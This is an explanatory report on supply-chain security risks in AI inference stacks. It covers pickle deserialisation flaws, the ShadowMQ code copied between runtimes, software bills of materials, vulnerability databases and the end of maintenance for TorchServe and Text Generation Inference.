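# Supply-chain security risks of third-party AI inference runtimes and open-source model stacks

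## What an inference stack is and who maintains it

Inference is the use of a trained AI model. A program loads the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and computes an output for each input. An inference stack is all the software involved, from the program that accepts requests down to the driver of the graphics processor that does the arithmetic. Most organisations write little of it themselves. They download a model that somebody else trained and run it on software from open-source projects, start-ups and chip makers, which in turn needs packages from other projects. These outside parties, and the registries and websites that distribute their files, form the stack's supply chain. The stack's security depends on people the operator has mostly never heard of and seldom has a contract with.

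### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a contract. The assistant, an ordinary application, sends the text to a gateway, which is a program that passes requests from applications to one or more models. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway. Applications send it requests in one format, whichever model receives them, and each application or person holds a "virtual" key with its own budget and rate limit. The organisation's real, billable keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider stay in the gateway. The company BerriAI develops LiteLLM, according to Real Python's *LiteLLM* entry. The code is open source, and a paid licence adds features such as single sign-on.

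If the organisation runs the model itself, the gateway forwards the request to a model server. A model server combines an inference runtime (often called an engine), which loads the weights and computes the outputs, with the network interface that clients connect to. The open-source project vLLM supplies both. Its *Architecture Overview* describes a program split into several processes. The API server process receives the request, cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments the model works on, and loads any images or sound. It passes the result over a socket to the engine core, which decides which waiting requests to compute next and manages the memory for unfinished ones. The engine core gives the work to worker processes, one for each graphics processor, which hold the weights and do the computing. The answer then streams back to the client through the API server. Untrusted images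 are therefore handled by the same program that holds the weights, often on the same machine.

The PyTorch Foundation hosts vLLM, so the project adopts the foundation's open governance model, unlike projects in the foundation's wider "ecosystem", which govern themselves. A group of named project leads plans the work. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, only individuals, not companies, can hold the right to merge code. A change normally needs approval from at least one person with that right, though the lead maintainers may merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly. Most of these people have employers, however. In *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, Luu (2026) thanks contributors to the project's testing from Red Hat, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Meta and Google, and only a couple of independent ones. Several project leads are listed there under Red Hat or Inferact, Luu's own company. A good deal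 of the work on vLLM therefore comes from employees whose firms could reassign them.

llama.cpp, a runtime in C and C++ that also works on ordinary laptops, has a different history. It includes a model server of its own, llama-server. The small company behind it, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), a Japanese news report, the project stays open source and community-led and the same team goes on maintaining it. Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for model files. It is also responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, for Transformers, the library that most releases of language models use. That makes one company important at three places in the chain. At the other extreme, the part of llama-server that speaks HTTP is cpp-httplib, a small library that an individual developer publishes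 under a free licence.

Below the runtime come the numerical libraries. vLLM does much of its arithmetic through PyTorch, which gives it one interface to the chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and others. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* gives an idea of what else sits at this level. It is a container image, meaning a package that holds a program along with nearly everything the program needs in order to run. Besides vLLM 0.24.0 it contains:

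- an early build of PyTorch 2.13;
- FlashInfer 0.6.14 and FlashAttention 2.7.4, which supply fast routines for attention, one of the costliest steps in a language model;
- Transformers 5.6.1, for the definitions of the models;
- XGrammar 0.2.0, which forces a model's output into a prescribed format such as JSON.

Each of these has its own maintainers and release dates. Users of the image also have to wait for NVIDIA to repackage each project's fixes.

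The bottom layers come from the chip maker. On NVIDIA hardware, they are the CUDA Toolkit, which contains a runtime library and various mathematical libraries, then the driver, and then the graphics processor. Part of the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, with the highest privileges on the machine. The toolkit and driver versions must be compatible. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that a newer driver works with an older toolkit, but an older driver works with a newer toolkit only under certain conditions, and across major versions only with an extra package. A security fix near the top of the stack can therefore require other upgrades. For example, the new runtime may need a new PyTorch, which needs a new toolkit, which the machine's driver is too old to support.

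A web page can also run a model on the visitor's own device. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a JavaScript library that loads a model into the browser and answers requests there in the format that servers use. The library runs its CPU code as WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers execute inside a confined block of memory, and does the heavy arithmetic on the graphics processor through WebGPU, the browser's interface to it.

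### Model files, and why some of them can run code

The weights also come from outside, in one of four common formats. Traditional PyTorch files store them with pickle, Python's built-in method for turning a program's objects into bytes. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced, stores a short header with the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp loads, packs the weights, the vocabulary and the settings into a single file. An ONNX file stores the model's computation as a graph of standard operations, usually with the weights, so that different runtimes can execute it.

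Of the four, pickle is the one whose design allows a file to specify which functions the loading program will call. Pickle has no fixed procedure for deserialising every kind of Python object, that is, rebuilding it from stored or transmitted bytes. Instead, the file can name a function that builds the object and supply the arguments. On loading, Python imports the module that contains the function and calls the function with those arguments. In a legitimate file, the function assembles a table of weights. But by default, the file can name any function that Python can import on that machine, including those that start other programs. The file need not contain any program code, and the call happens during loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

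The reference page for Python's *pickle* module opens with a warning about this: "Only unpickle data you trust." It adds that reading untrusted JSON, a plain text format for data, does not in itself create the same vulnerability. The page describes two partial remedies. A cryptographic signature reveals whether anyone has altered the file since a known party signed it, but does not help if that party was hostile or careless. A program can also replace the step that looks up functions with a version that allows only a short list of harmless ones, though the protection depends on which functions are on the list.

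Pickle also appears outside model files. *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in an older vLLM engine. When that engine ran across several machines, the secondary machines unpickled any data they received over a socket connected to the primary one. An attacker who controlled that data could run their own programs on the secondary machines over the network, which is called remote code execution. This is usually the worst outcome an advisory describes, because the attacker gains every right the attacked program had. vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because the older engine was already off by default and the change would have been invasive. They advised users to keep such machines on a secure network. The newer engine does not have the flaw.

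### The vocabulary of advisories

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, which databases, scanners and maintainers can all use to refer to the same flaw. Intel, which packages vLLM for its own graphics processors, states in the notes to one container image that vLLM depends on diskcache version 5.6.3, that this version is reportedly affected by CVE-2025-69872, and that diskcache's developers had not resolved the vulnerability. diskcache is a dependency of vLLM, meaning a package that vLLM needs in order to run. Any package that diskcache needed would be a transitive dependency of vLLM. An operator who chose vLLM may first learn that it depends on diskcache from a notice like Intel's.

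Most CVEs also carry a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score from 0 to 10. The base score, which advisories usually print, combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires beforehand, and how badly it damages secrecy, correctness and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores from 9.0 are critical. The base score describes the flaw in general, not whether a particular installation uses the faulty feature or whether outsiders can reach it, so it may be reasonable to fix a 6.5 on a public server before a 9.8 on an isolated test machine.

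Pinning means fixing a dependency to an exact version. Without it, an installer may fetch whatever version is newest that day. Luu gives an example from vLLM in which a test passes on Monday and crashes on Wednesday, though none of the project's own changes explains the failure. After hours of searching, the cause turns out to be a new FlashInfer release that the build had picked up. The project now generates lock files for its tests, which list an exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. Its developers renew these files periodically and rerun the whole test suite each time. A stricter pin adds a cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file's contents, so that the installer refuses a file whose contents have changed even if its version number has not. Pinning also holds back security fixes, and the resulting gap between the version in use and the newest version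 with the fixes is called version lag.

### Four ways in which harm arrives

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a supply-chain adversary as someone who can tamper with model files, tokenizers, packages, plug-ins or tool descriptions. It also counts vulnerable dependencies among the weaknesses of the packaging stage. For an operator, tampering is one of four cases. It is the one people tend to think of first, but the other three can occur without an adversary among the suppliers. An imaginary insurer that runs an assistant for claims handlers on its own server can illustrate all four.

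An honest flaw is a mistake by well-meaning programmers. The insurer's model server uses a package that decodes photographs, and the package's author forgot to check whether each picture is as large as its header declares. A claimant can overwrite part of the server's memory by uploading a deliberately malformed photograph. The author publishes a corrected version within days of hearing about the flaw, but the insurer remains at risk until it installs that version.

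With a malicious release, by contrast, the newest version is the dangerous one. Suppose someone steals the password of the maintainer of a small text-processing package and publishes an altered version under the package's real name, through its normal channel. When installed, the altered version copies every access key it can find to an outside address. The insurer rebuilds its server each night from the latest versions, so it has the altered package by morning, while a competitor with pinned versions does not. The same can happen to a model file if the thief gets into the account its developers use to publish it.

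A project reaches end of maintenance when its maintainers no longer promise security fixes. Some projects announce this, but many don't. Suppose the two people who wrote the insurer's transcription server take new jobs and stop looking at it. Nothing breaks in the first year, but when a researcher eventually reports a flaw, nobody is there to fix it. The insurer then has to repair unfamiliar code itself or replace the component in a hurry.

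Finally, a version change can alter security or behaviour even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a new release of the insurer's runtime rounds numbers differently to run faster, and turns on an administration page by default. The weights are unchanged, but the assistant now approves a few claims it used to refer to a human, and anyone on the office network can open the page. The change in approvals is an example of behaviour drift, a change in a model's outputs that comes from the runtime, its version or its settings.

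Installing updates soon after release fixes unintentional flaws, but it also brings in malicious releases and unexpected changes sooner. Staying on a tested version keeps those out for a while, but known flaws accumulate.

### What an attacker gains from an inference server

An attacker can probably make money fastest from access keys. A gateway holds the provider keys of a whole organisation, and anyone who copies them can sell them or run up bills in the organisation's name. Prompts often matter more to the victim than to the thief, because people paste contracts, medical notes and source code into assistants. This text passes through the gateway and the model server in readable form. The weights matter if the organisation has trained or adapted the model itself, since a copy gives the attacker the result of that work. An attacker may also change the weights. vLLM's *Security* guide lists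 a command that updates a running model's weights among those that the server's API key does not protect, so someone who can merely reach the server might alter its answers without breaking into the machine.

Computing power itself attracts intruders, because graphics processors are expensive to rent. An intruder can use the model for free or, with remote code execution, run other software on the hardware. They can also stop the service by pausing it or exhausting its memory.

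The server can also give users a way into the internal network. Model servers that accept images often fetch them from a web address in the request. Unless the operator restricts those addresses, a user can make the server connect to systems that only machines inside the network can reach, such as an internal database or the service that issues credentials to a cloud provider's machines.

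## Listing what the stack contains, including copied code

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions. It is mainly useful when somebody publishes a new flaw, because an operator can look up in minutes which machines, if any, run the faulty component, instead of going through the machines themselves. Programs called scanners generate most of the list automatically, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format, and then check each component's name and version against databases of security advisories. If a component is missing from the list, or has a different name in the database, the scanner gives no warning, and its report looks the same as it would for a component with no known flaws.

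### Deciding what to list

Most of the flaws that researchers have reported are outside the runtime and the gateway, the obvious entries in the list. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sorted 529 vulnerabilities from about 75 projects by what the faulty software does. Chat pages and other user-facing applications had 210, tools for logging, tracking experiments and managing models had 124, and training frameworks had 67. Model servers had 21, gateways 10 and inference libraries 7. MLflow, a tracking tool, had 44 by itself, compared with 5 for llama.cpp.

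These counts partly reflect where people were looking. Two thirds of the reports the researchers read in detail came from huntr, a site that pays rewards for finding flaws in AI software. The collection also stops in October 2024, before most of the runtime flaws described below became public, so the low number for inference libraries does not mean they are safe. Still, a tracking tool that somebody installed for a trial and then forgot belongs on the list too, because it may hold the same keys and model files as the server.

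### Building the list

If the insurer from the previous section runs its claims assistant on vLLM inside a container, the list should describe the finished container image rather than the insurer's source files, because the image holds the versions that actually run.

The declared packages are the easiest to list, because the insurer's developers have named them in a file such as requirements.txt, which a scanner can read in a second. The scanner will miss anything a build script installs separately. If the file gives a range of versions, the scanner also cannot determine which one the installer chose.

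Dependency files can be very incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searched the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models for import statements, the lines that load packages in a Python program. It found 482 different packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. The average repository imported about 39 packages, while the average dependency file listed about 12. Part of that gap is expected, since nobody needs to declare the standard library. But many repositories had no dependency file at all. The paper gives the number with one as 30 in its data description and 33 in its results.

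Of those 33, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Among exact pins, 19.8% named a vulnerable version, while 28.5% of ranges included one, but these figures don't measure the same risk. A pin to a vulnerable version installs that version, whereas an installer choosing from a range will normally take the newest version, which may well have the fix. The repositories were created in 2021 on average, and developers use them to publish model code, not to run servers, so the 75.8% doesn't estimate how many running servers are vulnerable. It is still a good reason to read a model's requirements file before copying it into a server.

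Transitive packages usually outnumber the declared ones. Python's standard installer, pip, creates a small directory for each package it installs, listing the package's name, version and requirements. A scanner that reads these directories in the image finds nearly all of the packages, including ones that nobody at the insurer has heard of, such as the diskcache package in Intel's notice. The scanner misses packages that the server downloads when it starts, and packages whose records a developer deleted to make the image smaller.

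*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a flaw can spread through such indirect connections. It maps 13,486 packages related to language models on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, with 28,704 dependencies between them, and traces 180 known vulnerabilities through the network. A vulnerability reached an average of 8.3 packages in the first layer, 142.1 in the second and 237.8 in the third. A few very popular packages raise these averages, and the medians are 3, 5 and 31. One deserialisation flaw in Transformers, CVE-2023-6730, reached 1,336 packages. Hu and colleagues point out that these packages are not all necessarily vulnerable, because a program is at risk only if it calls the faulty function. Scanners generally do not check whether it does, so some of their warnings will concern code that never runs.

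Below the Python packages, the image contains a small Linux system, with libraries for encryption, compression and other common tasks. Distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu keep a database of everything their package manager has installed, and the scanner reads that as well. The database omits any library that the image's author compiled from source or copied in by hand. The scanner can also report flaws that have already been fixed, because distributions often repair an old version of a library instead of moving to the new one. It needs the distribution's own advisories to identify these repaired versions. The scan also misses the graphics processor's driver, which belongs to the host machine and not to the image, so the insurer has to record each machine's driver and kernel versions separately.

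Compiled libraries inside a Python package are harder to find. Pillow, the usual Python library for opening pictures, ships with compiled copies of several C libraries that decode individual picture formats. pip records only Pillow, as do many scanners, so an advisory about one of the decoders may match nothing unless someone has also published it under Pillow's name. The Linux system in the container image may have its own copy of the same decoder, and updating that copy does not update the one inside Pillow.

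With llama-server, scanners have no separate file to find, because the compiler builds cpp-httplib, a small HTTP library, into the finished program without a label identifying it. An operator can check the project's source code for the version in use, particularly the build files and directories with names like "vendor" or "third_party", and add any copied code to the inventory by hand. For Python packages, PEP 770, accepted in 2025, defines a fixed place where a package's makers can put a bill of materials, which scanners can read if the makers provide one.

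Finally, the list should include the model files. A package scanner treats these as large files without a package name, and if the server downloads them at start-up, they are not in the image at all. The insurer should record the site and repository they came from, the exact revision, the format and a cryptographic hash of each file. It should also list the tokenizer, the settings and any Python files that came with the weights. CycloneDX has a component type for models, so these entries can go into the same document as the packages. The insurer can then establish later which weights produced a particular answer, and find the affected servers if the publisher announces that someone tampered with a file. However, the entries will seldom trigger an automatic warning, because advisory databases are organised around packages.

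### Comparing the list with known flaws

GitHub's advisory database, a common source for scanners, identifies affected software by registry, package name and version range. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 of its entries that mention language-model software, published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 162 concern Python packages from PyPI, 96 concern JavaScript packages from npm, and the rest concern Go, PHP, Rust and Java. None is listed under C or C++, for which the database has no registry, so people who run llama.cpp also need to follow the project's own security announcements.

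Shifat and colleagues found no new type of programming mistake peculiar to language models, which suggests that ordinary scanning tools suit this software reasonably well. Code injection was the most common flaw, with 24 entries, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. They also labelled 100 entries by hand, using a list of risks from the security foundation OWASP, and put 44 under supply chain, a broad category that covers compromised models and data as well as dependencies.

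A component may match a known vulnerability that has no fix. Of the 162 entries for PyPI packages, 30 had no fix when the researchers collected them. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of their 529 vulnerabilities but judged 24 of the fixes ineffective. Those 24 led to 34 further vulnerabilities. For example, MLflow's developers tried to stop users from deleting files outside a permitted folder (CVE-2023-6831), but their check missed some ways of writing the path, and the same problem came back as CVE-2024-1560. The insurer should therefore keep comparing a component with the databases after upgrading it.

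Finding no matches is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Liu and colleagues looked up 890 vulnerabilities in the packages that their 52 repositories used. Half had stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. An earlier study of Python packages in general had found a median of 39 months. The exact figure may not apply to an inference server, because TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the administration tool Ansible account for 71% of the 890, and an ordinary vLLM or llama.cpp server needs none of them. But if the delay is similar, many of the flaws that databases will list in 2030 are already in the versions running today. It therefore makes sense to keep the list and compare it with the databases every day, rather than scan once before release.

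Few of the repositories show signs of such a routine. Only nine of the 52 had merged any change that dealt with a vulnerability. Most of those changes upgraded a package, and half of the upgrades came fairly quickly, within 11 days of the fixed version's release.

### ShadowMQ

None of this would have uncovered ShadowMQ, Oligo Security's name for a flaw that spread between inference runtimes when their developers copied each other's code.

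In 2024, researchers at Oligo found a flaw in how Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, handled incoming messages. It used recv_pyobj, a convenience function in pyzmq, the Python version of the messaging library ZeroMQ. The function receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Pickle data can specify which functions the receiving program calls, so this is safe only if every possible sender is trustworthy. Llama Stack's sockets were open to the network and did not check who was sending, so anyone who could reach them could run code on the machine. Oligo reported the flaw to Meta, which replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024.

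The researchers found nearly the same flaw in five more runtimes: vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. In some cases they could trace how it got there. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The copying that Oligo documents in detail starts with vLLM, although The Hacker News, a security news site, describes the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause of the others. Llama Stack was where Oligo first noticed the problem. The developers at Meta and NVIDIA may have chosen the same convenient method independently.

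Suppose the insurer had run SGLang instead of vLLM in the summer of 2025, with a complete bill of materials. The list would have contained pyzmq and Python, which includes pickle. Both worked as documented, and the flaw was in a few lines of SGLang's own code that connected pyzmq to pickle. The same flaw in vLLM had become public in May 2025 as CVE-2025-30165, in an advisory for the vllm package. A scanner would have searched the insurer's list for that name, found only sglang, and reported nothing. A more thorough inventory of packages would not have helped, because the copied file had no name or version of its own. It was part of SGLang, which had no CVE for the flaw.

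| Project | CVE | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default; did not repair the old one |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of each message's origin (version 0.18.2) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None at the time | Partial fixes as of November 2025 |
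| Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix as of November 2025 |

Some repairs are stronger than others. Meta and Modular removed the cause by switching to JSON and msgpack, a compact binary format, which carry only data. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a check value that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects messages without a valid one. This blocks attackers who lack the key, but one who obtains it may still be able to send harmful messages. vLLM's flaw is in the older engine described in the previous section. The new default engine only avoids the flaw, as The Hacker News reports, although Oligo Security counts it as fixed.

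In March 2026 CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, announced two more places where SGLang unpickled ZeroMQ messages from unauthenticated senders. They were the multimodal generation module (CVE-2026-3059) and a feature that runs a model's encoder separately from the rest of the model (CVE-2026-3060). Each flaw mattered only on servers with the affected feature switched on, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the first flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. If that range is right, SGLang's developers had introduced this unsafe pattern again in fairly new code.

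Four months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another case, CVE-2026-14890, in an optional backup feature for models that run across several processors. As of 16 July 2026, there was no patch, and the maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC. They had begun to move the code to msgpack, but pickle was still the default. Until a patch arrives, CERT/CC recommends keeping the service away from untrusted networks and setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false".

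These later flaws do have CVE numbers, so a scanner can find them, though not necessarily at once. INCIBE listed CVE-2026-3059 on 12 March 2026, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-539* (2026), which describes the same flaw under the package name that pip uses, dates from 29 June. An operator whose scanner relied on the OSV entry alone would have had no warning for more than three months. A scanner that draws on several databases is therefore a better choice.

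### Finding copied code

A bill of materials can record copied code once someone has found it. CycloneDX has a field for a component's ancestors, and SPDX can describe a fragment of a file and its origin. Scanners that work from package records leave these fields empty, so copied code has to be found another way.

The easiest way to find copied code is to search a project's source code for phrases such as "adapted from", "copied from" and "based on". This takes minutes and would have found the SGLang file. The insurer could then note in its list that SGLang contains code from vLLM, and check SGLang by hand whenever an advisory for vLLM appears. The search misses code that developers copied without saying so.

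Snippet matching can find some of those cases. A tool cuts the source code into short overlapping pieces, computes a fingerprint of each and looks the fingerprints up in an index of public code. Many of the fingerprints still match after small edits, whereas a hash of the whole file no longer matches once a single line changes. The fingerprints stop matching after a thorough rewrite or a translation into another programming language. The tool also reports many standard phrases that thousands of projects share. A true match does not show who copied from whom, or whether the copy dates from before or after a fix, so someone has to work that out from the two projects' histories.

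For a known flaw, it is often better to search for the dangerous pattern than to trace where code was copied from. Searching all installed Python packages for recv_pyobj and for functions that load pickle data would have found the risky lines whether or not anyone had copied them. It would also have returned many harmless ones, such as where a program reads back a file it wrote itself. More advanced tools use taint analysis, which tries to separate the two by following data from an untrusted source to a dangerous function. Wang and colleagues explain that this works less well for AI software because it is hard to give the tool a general rule. The untrusted sources in a web application are well known, such as user forms, but a model file can come from many remote locations and enter the program in many ways.

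An operator can also use standard system commands to list the ports on which a running server is listening. This helps because each ShadowMQ flaw needed a socket that accepted messages from the network. If the insurer's model server should accept connections on one port and the list shows four, somebody needs to find out what the other three are for. Oligo's researchers made a similar check from outside and found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. They do not report how many unpickled what they received. An open port does not prove that there is a flaw, but it is a reason to check the code behind it.

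Oligo sells a product that raises an alarm when a running program passes a ZeroMQ message to pickle. This kind of monitoring works regardless of where the code came from, but it detects only what the program does while it is being monitored. It would miss a vulnerable feature that nobody has turned on yet, such as SGLang's backup system.

The text search and the list of open ports are the right starting point for most operators, because they take an afternoon and need no new software. Snippet matching is worthwhile mainly for organisations that maintain their own modified runtime, since they have to find and repair the copied code themselves.

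## Judging whether a component is maintained, and replacing one that is not

Even a complete inventory doesn't show whether anyone will repair the components it lists, so the insurer should check that each component is maintained before adopting it and again at regular reviews, say every six months. It should check programs that handle outside requests most carefully.

### Signs of upkeep

The best sign that a component is maintained is a dated promise of support. In *Path forwards after PyTorch 2.6 Inference containers support ending June 30, 2026*, humanzz (2026), an Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer, quotes AWS's promise to supply security patches for those containers until the end of June, so customers knew by when they had to move.

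Projects mean different things by "maintenance mode." AWS's *Announcing maintenance mode for NxD Inference and NxD Core Inference APIs* says that AWS will release fixes only for critical security issues while support winds down. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* documentation uses the same phrase, but offers only to accept minor bug fixes and similar small changes written by others.

If a project gives no date, the insurer has to judge it by its record. The insurer can look at how recently the project released a security fix and how long users waited for it. Endor Labs, a software security company, also counts updates to earlier release lines as a sign of commitment. These updates let an operator install a fix without also taking a year's new features.

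An active project may still handle security reports badly. For example, SGLang's maintainers did not reply to CERT/CC about the pickle flaw in the project's backup feature. Past advisories often give the dates of the report and the fix, which show how long a project usually takes to fix a reported flaw.

The number of people who can publish a release also matters, and publishing is a separate right from merging code. If only one account can upload to the registry, no fixes can be released while its owner is ill, but each additional account is another one an attacker could compromise. A handful of publishers from more than one employer is a reasonable compromise.

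It also matters who pays the maintainers. Red Hat and Inferact employ several of vLLM's project leads, Hugging Face employs llama.cpp's core team, and some of SGLang's leading developers have founded a company, RadixArk. All three runtimes therefore have people with paid time to fix flaws, and Red Hat, which sells a supported version of vLLM, has its own customers to protect. But an employer can also reassign its staff, keep the best work for a paid product, or change the licence. Hugging Face changed the licence of Text Generation Inference in 2023. *Fork of Text Generation Inference* (Borisov, 2023) explains that the new licence was too restrictive for the hosting company DeepInfra, which started its own copy. Hugging Face later went back to the old licence. vLLM is better protected than the other two runtimes because a foundation hosts it and several companies contribute.

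Endor Labs considers a project less likely to be abandoned if its repository belongs to an organisation. That may be true on average, but the two abandoned projects described below belonged to well-funded organisations.

### What the Scorecard "Maintained" check measures

Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), inspects a project's public repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of several checks, including one called "Maintained". Under OpenSSF's rules for that check, an archived repository (one its owner has made read-only) gets the lowest score. A repository with at least one commit (a recorded code change) per week over the previous 90 days gets the highest. Activity by the project's members on reported issues earns part of the score. The check cannot assess a project less than 90 days old.

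This check measures only activity. A project could earn full marks with thirteen weekly spelling corrections, even if nobody on it could repair a memory error and nobody read the security mailbox. OpenSSF acknowledges that the score can also be too low, because a small finished library may need no changes for years. OpenSSF treats a low score as a reason to investigate further.

Activity also does not predict how long a project will last. According to ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, Text Generation Inference had 128 commits from 23 people, or about two and a half commits a week, in roughly the last year before it closed.

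Another Scorecard check, "Contributors", looks for recent work from at least three companies, but it relies on the self-reported "Company" field in GitHub profiles. The weekly public scans omit this check, so an operator who wants it has to run the tool. OpenSSF also warns that users can learn little about any particular practice from the overall score, and suggests testing directly for whatever matters to them, such as whether the repository is archived. The insurer would benefit from automating the archive test across its whole inventory.

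### TorchServe

Amazon and Meta jointly ran TorchServe, a server for all kinds of PyTorch models. It was the default way to serve PyTorch models on Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Its last release, 0.12.0, came out in September 2024. Its repository last changed on 6 August 2025 and is now archived. PyTorch states in a notice at the top of the repository that no further updates, bug fixes or security patches are planned, and that vulnerabilities may go unaddressed.

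Other signals are less clear. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe repeats the notice but also lists version 0.11.1 as supported, although that is not the last version. A Scorecard run of 11 August 2025, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, gave the project 0 for "Maintained" but 10 for having a security policy and 9 for code review. The overall score was 4.1, so a company that approved any project scoring above 4 would have approved TorchServe.

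The same run reported 101 known vulnerabilities. Some of their identifiers date from 2014, six years before TorchServe's first release, so some of the flaws must be in other packages, presumably old versions still listed in the repository's files. A running server probably has far fewer vulnerabilities, but nobody will now update those files.

The end of TorchServe also affected people who had never chosen it. According to humanzz, AWS's inference containers stopped keeping pace with new PyTorch versions because TorchServe had gone into maintenance mode. AWS's *Prebuilt SageMaker image support policy* describes a similar earlier case, in which a forecasting container has had no security patches since August 2024 because its underlying framework, MXNet, had reached end of maintenance.

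### What an empty vulnerability list means

A vulnerability tracker, stack.watch's *Pytorch Torchserve*, lists two flaws for 2023 and none for 2024, 2025 or 2026. Someone reading it might conclude that TorchServe had become safe. Official records list three more flaws in those years:

- CVE Program's *TorchServe bypass allowed_urls configuration* (2024) describes CVE-2024-35198, with a score of 9.8. Operators can restrict the web addresses from which TorchServe loads models, and the flaw let an attacker get round the restriction.
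- INCIBE's *CVE-2024-35199* (2024) describes a flaw with a score of 8.2. By default, two of the server's ports accepted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, not just from the machine itself.
- CVE Program's *Unclaimed S3 Bucket Usage in pytorch/serve* (2025) describes CVE-2024-6577. A script refers to a cloud storage area without checking who owns it.

Version 0.11.0 fixed the first two. The stack.watch site warns that flaws may appear under a different product name, and the record for CVE-2024-35198 gives the product name as "serve". Another tracker, *PyTorch serve Vulnerabilities*, uses that name and lists four flaws since 2023, one fewer than the five in these sources.

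The missing flaws may be due to a backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database. Many tools take product names from this database, whose staff add them to new CVE entries by hand. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the database, reports that it has been unable to clear the backlog, which began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, it has added such details only to entries that meet its priority criteria, and it has not scheduled work on the older backlog. However, there is no evidence that these particular entries were in the backlog.

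Databases organised by package name have gaps too. The Python community's advisory database added its entry for CVE-2024-35198, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-554* (2026), on 29 June 2026, almost two years after the official record. Its entry for the storage flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1973* (2026), lists 0.11.0 as the last affected version but gives no fixed version. A scanner relying on this entry will not report the flaw in 0.12.0, even if nobody has repaired the script. The flaw matters little to most operators, as the script appears to upload the developers' own test results, but a serious flaw could go unreported in the same way.

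So far, people have found flaws in TorchServe that the tracker missed. They may find fewer from now on, because researchers have little reason to study a program that nobody will repair. If the median delay of 56 months that Liu and colleagues found held for TorchServe, half of the flaws introduced in its last release would still be undisclosed in the spring of 2029. An empty list is good evidence only when people are still looking for flaws and the database uses the right name.

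### Text Generation Inference

Text Generation Inference (TGI) is Hugging Face's model server for language models, first released in 2022. The company was still extending it in January 2025, when *Introducing multi-backends (TRT-LLM, vLLM) support for Text Generation Inference* (2025) announced that TGI's interface would also work with other companies' engines underneath. By the end of that year, with little warning, the project was in maintenance mode.

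Hugging Face's notice has no date. Spheron's *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out graphics processors, puts the announcement in December 2025 and says the repository became read-only on 21 March 2026. GitHub data in Enterprise DNA's *text-generation-inference* support the March date, listing the repository as archived and last updated on 21 March. The last release, 3.3.7, came out on 19 December 2025. Users therefore had about three months between the announcement and the end of all fixes.

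Hugging Face recommends vLLM or SGLang instead of TGI, and llama.cpp or MLX, a framework for Apple's chips, for local use. It contributes to these engines, which have adopted TGI's practice of relying on the Transformers library for model definitions.

Months later, much of the public information was still wrong. In August 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still said that small fixes would be accepted, although the repository was read-only. In July, Mistral AI's *Text Generation Inference* page still told users to install version 2.0.3. A company blog post, CallSphere's *Hugging Face TGI in 2026* (2026), claimed in April that TGI had "relaunched" with a new core. The repository itself is the place to check whether a component is maintained, and checking takes a minute.

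New flaws will keep being found in the packages that TGI depends on, and TGI will not move to the repaired versions. Some operators still see no hurry to replace it. *TGI* (2026), a practical guide to the software, argues that a stable engine can be an advantage when models and prompts change so often. This is a fair point about behaviour, since a frozen runtime with frozen settings behaves predictably. Given the security flaws, the argument is reasonable for an isolated research machine but poor for a server that processes claimants' documents.

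### Isolating, paying, forking or migrating

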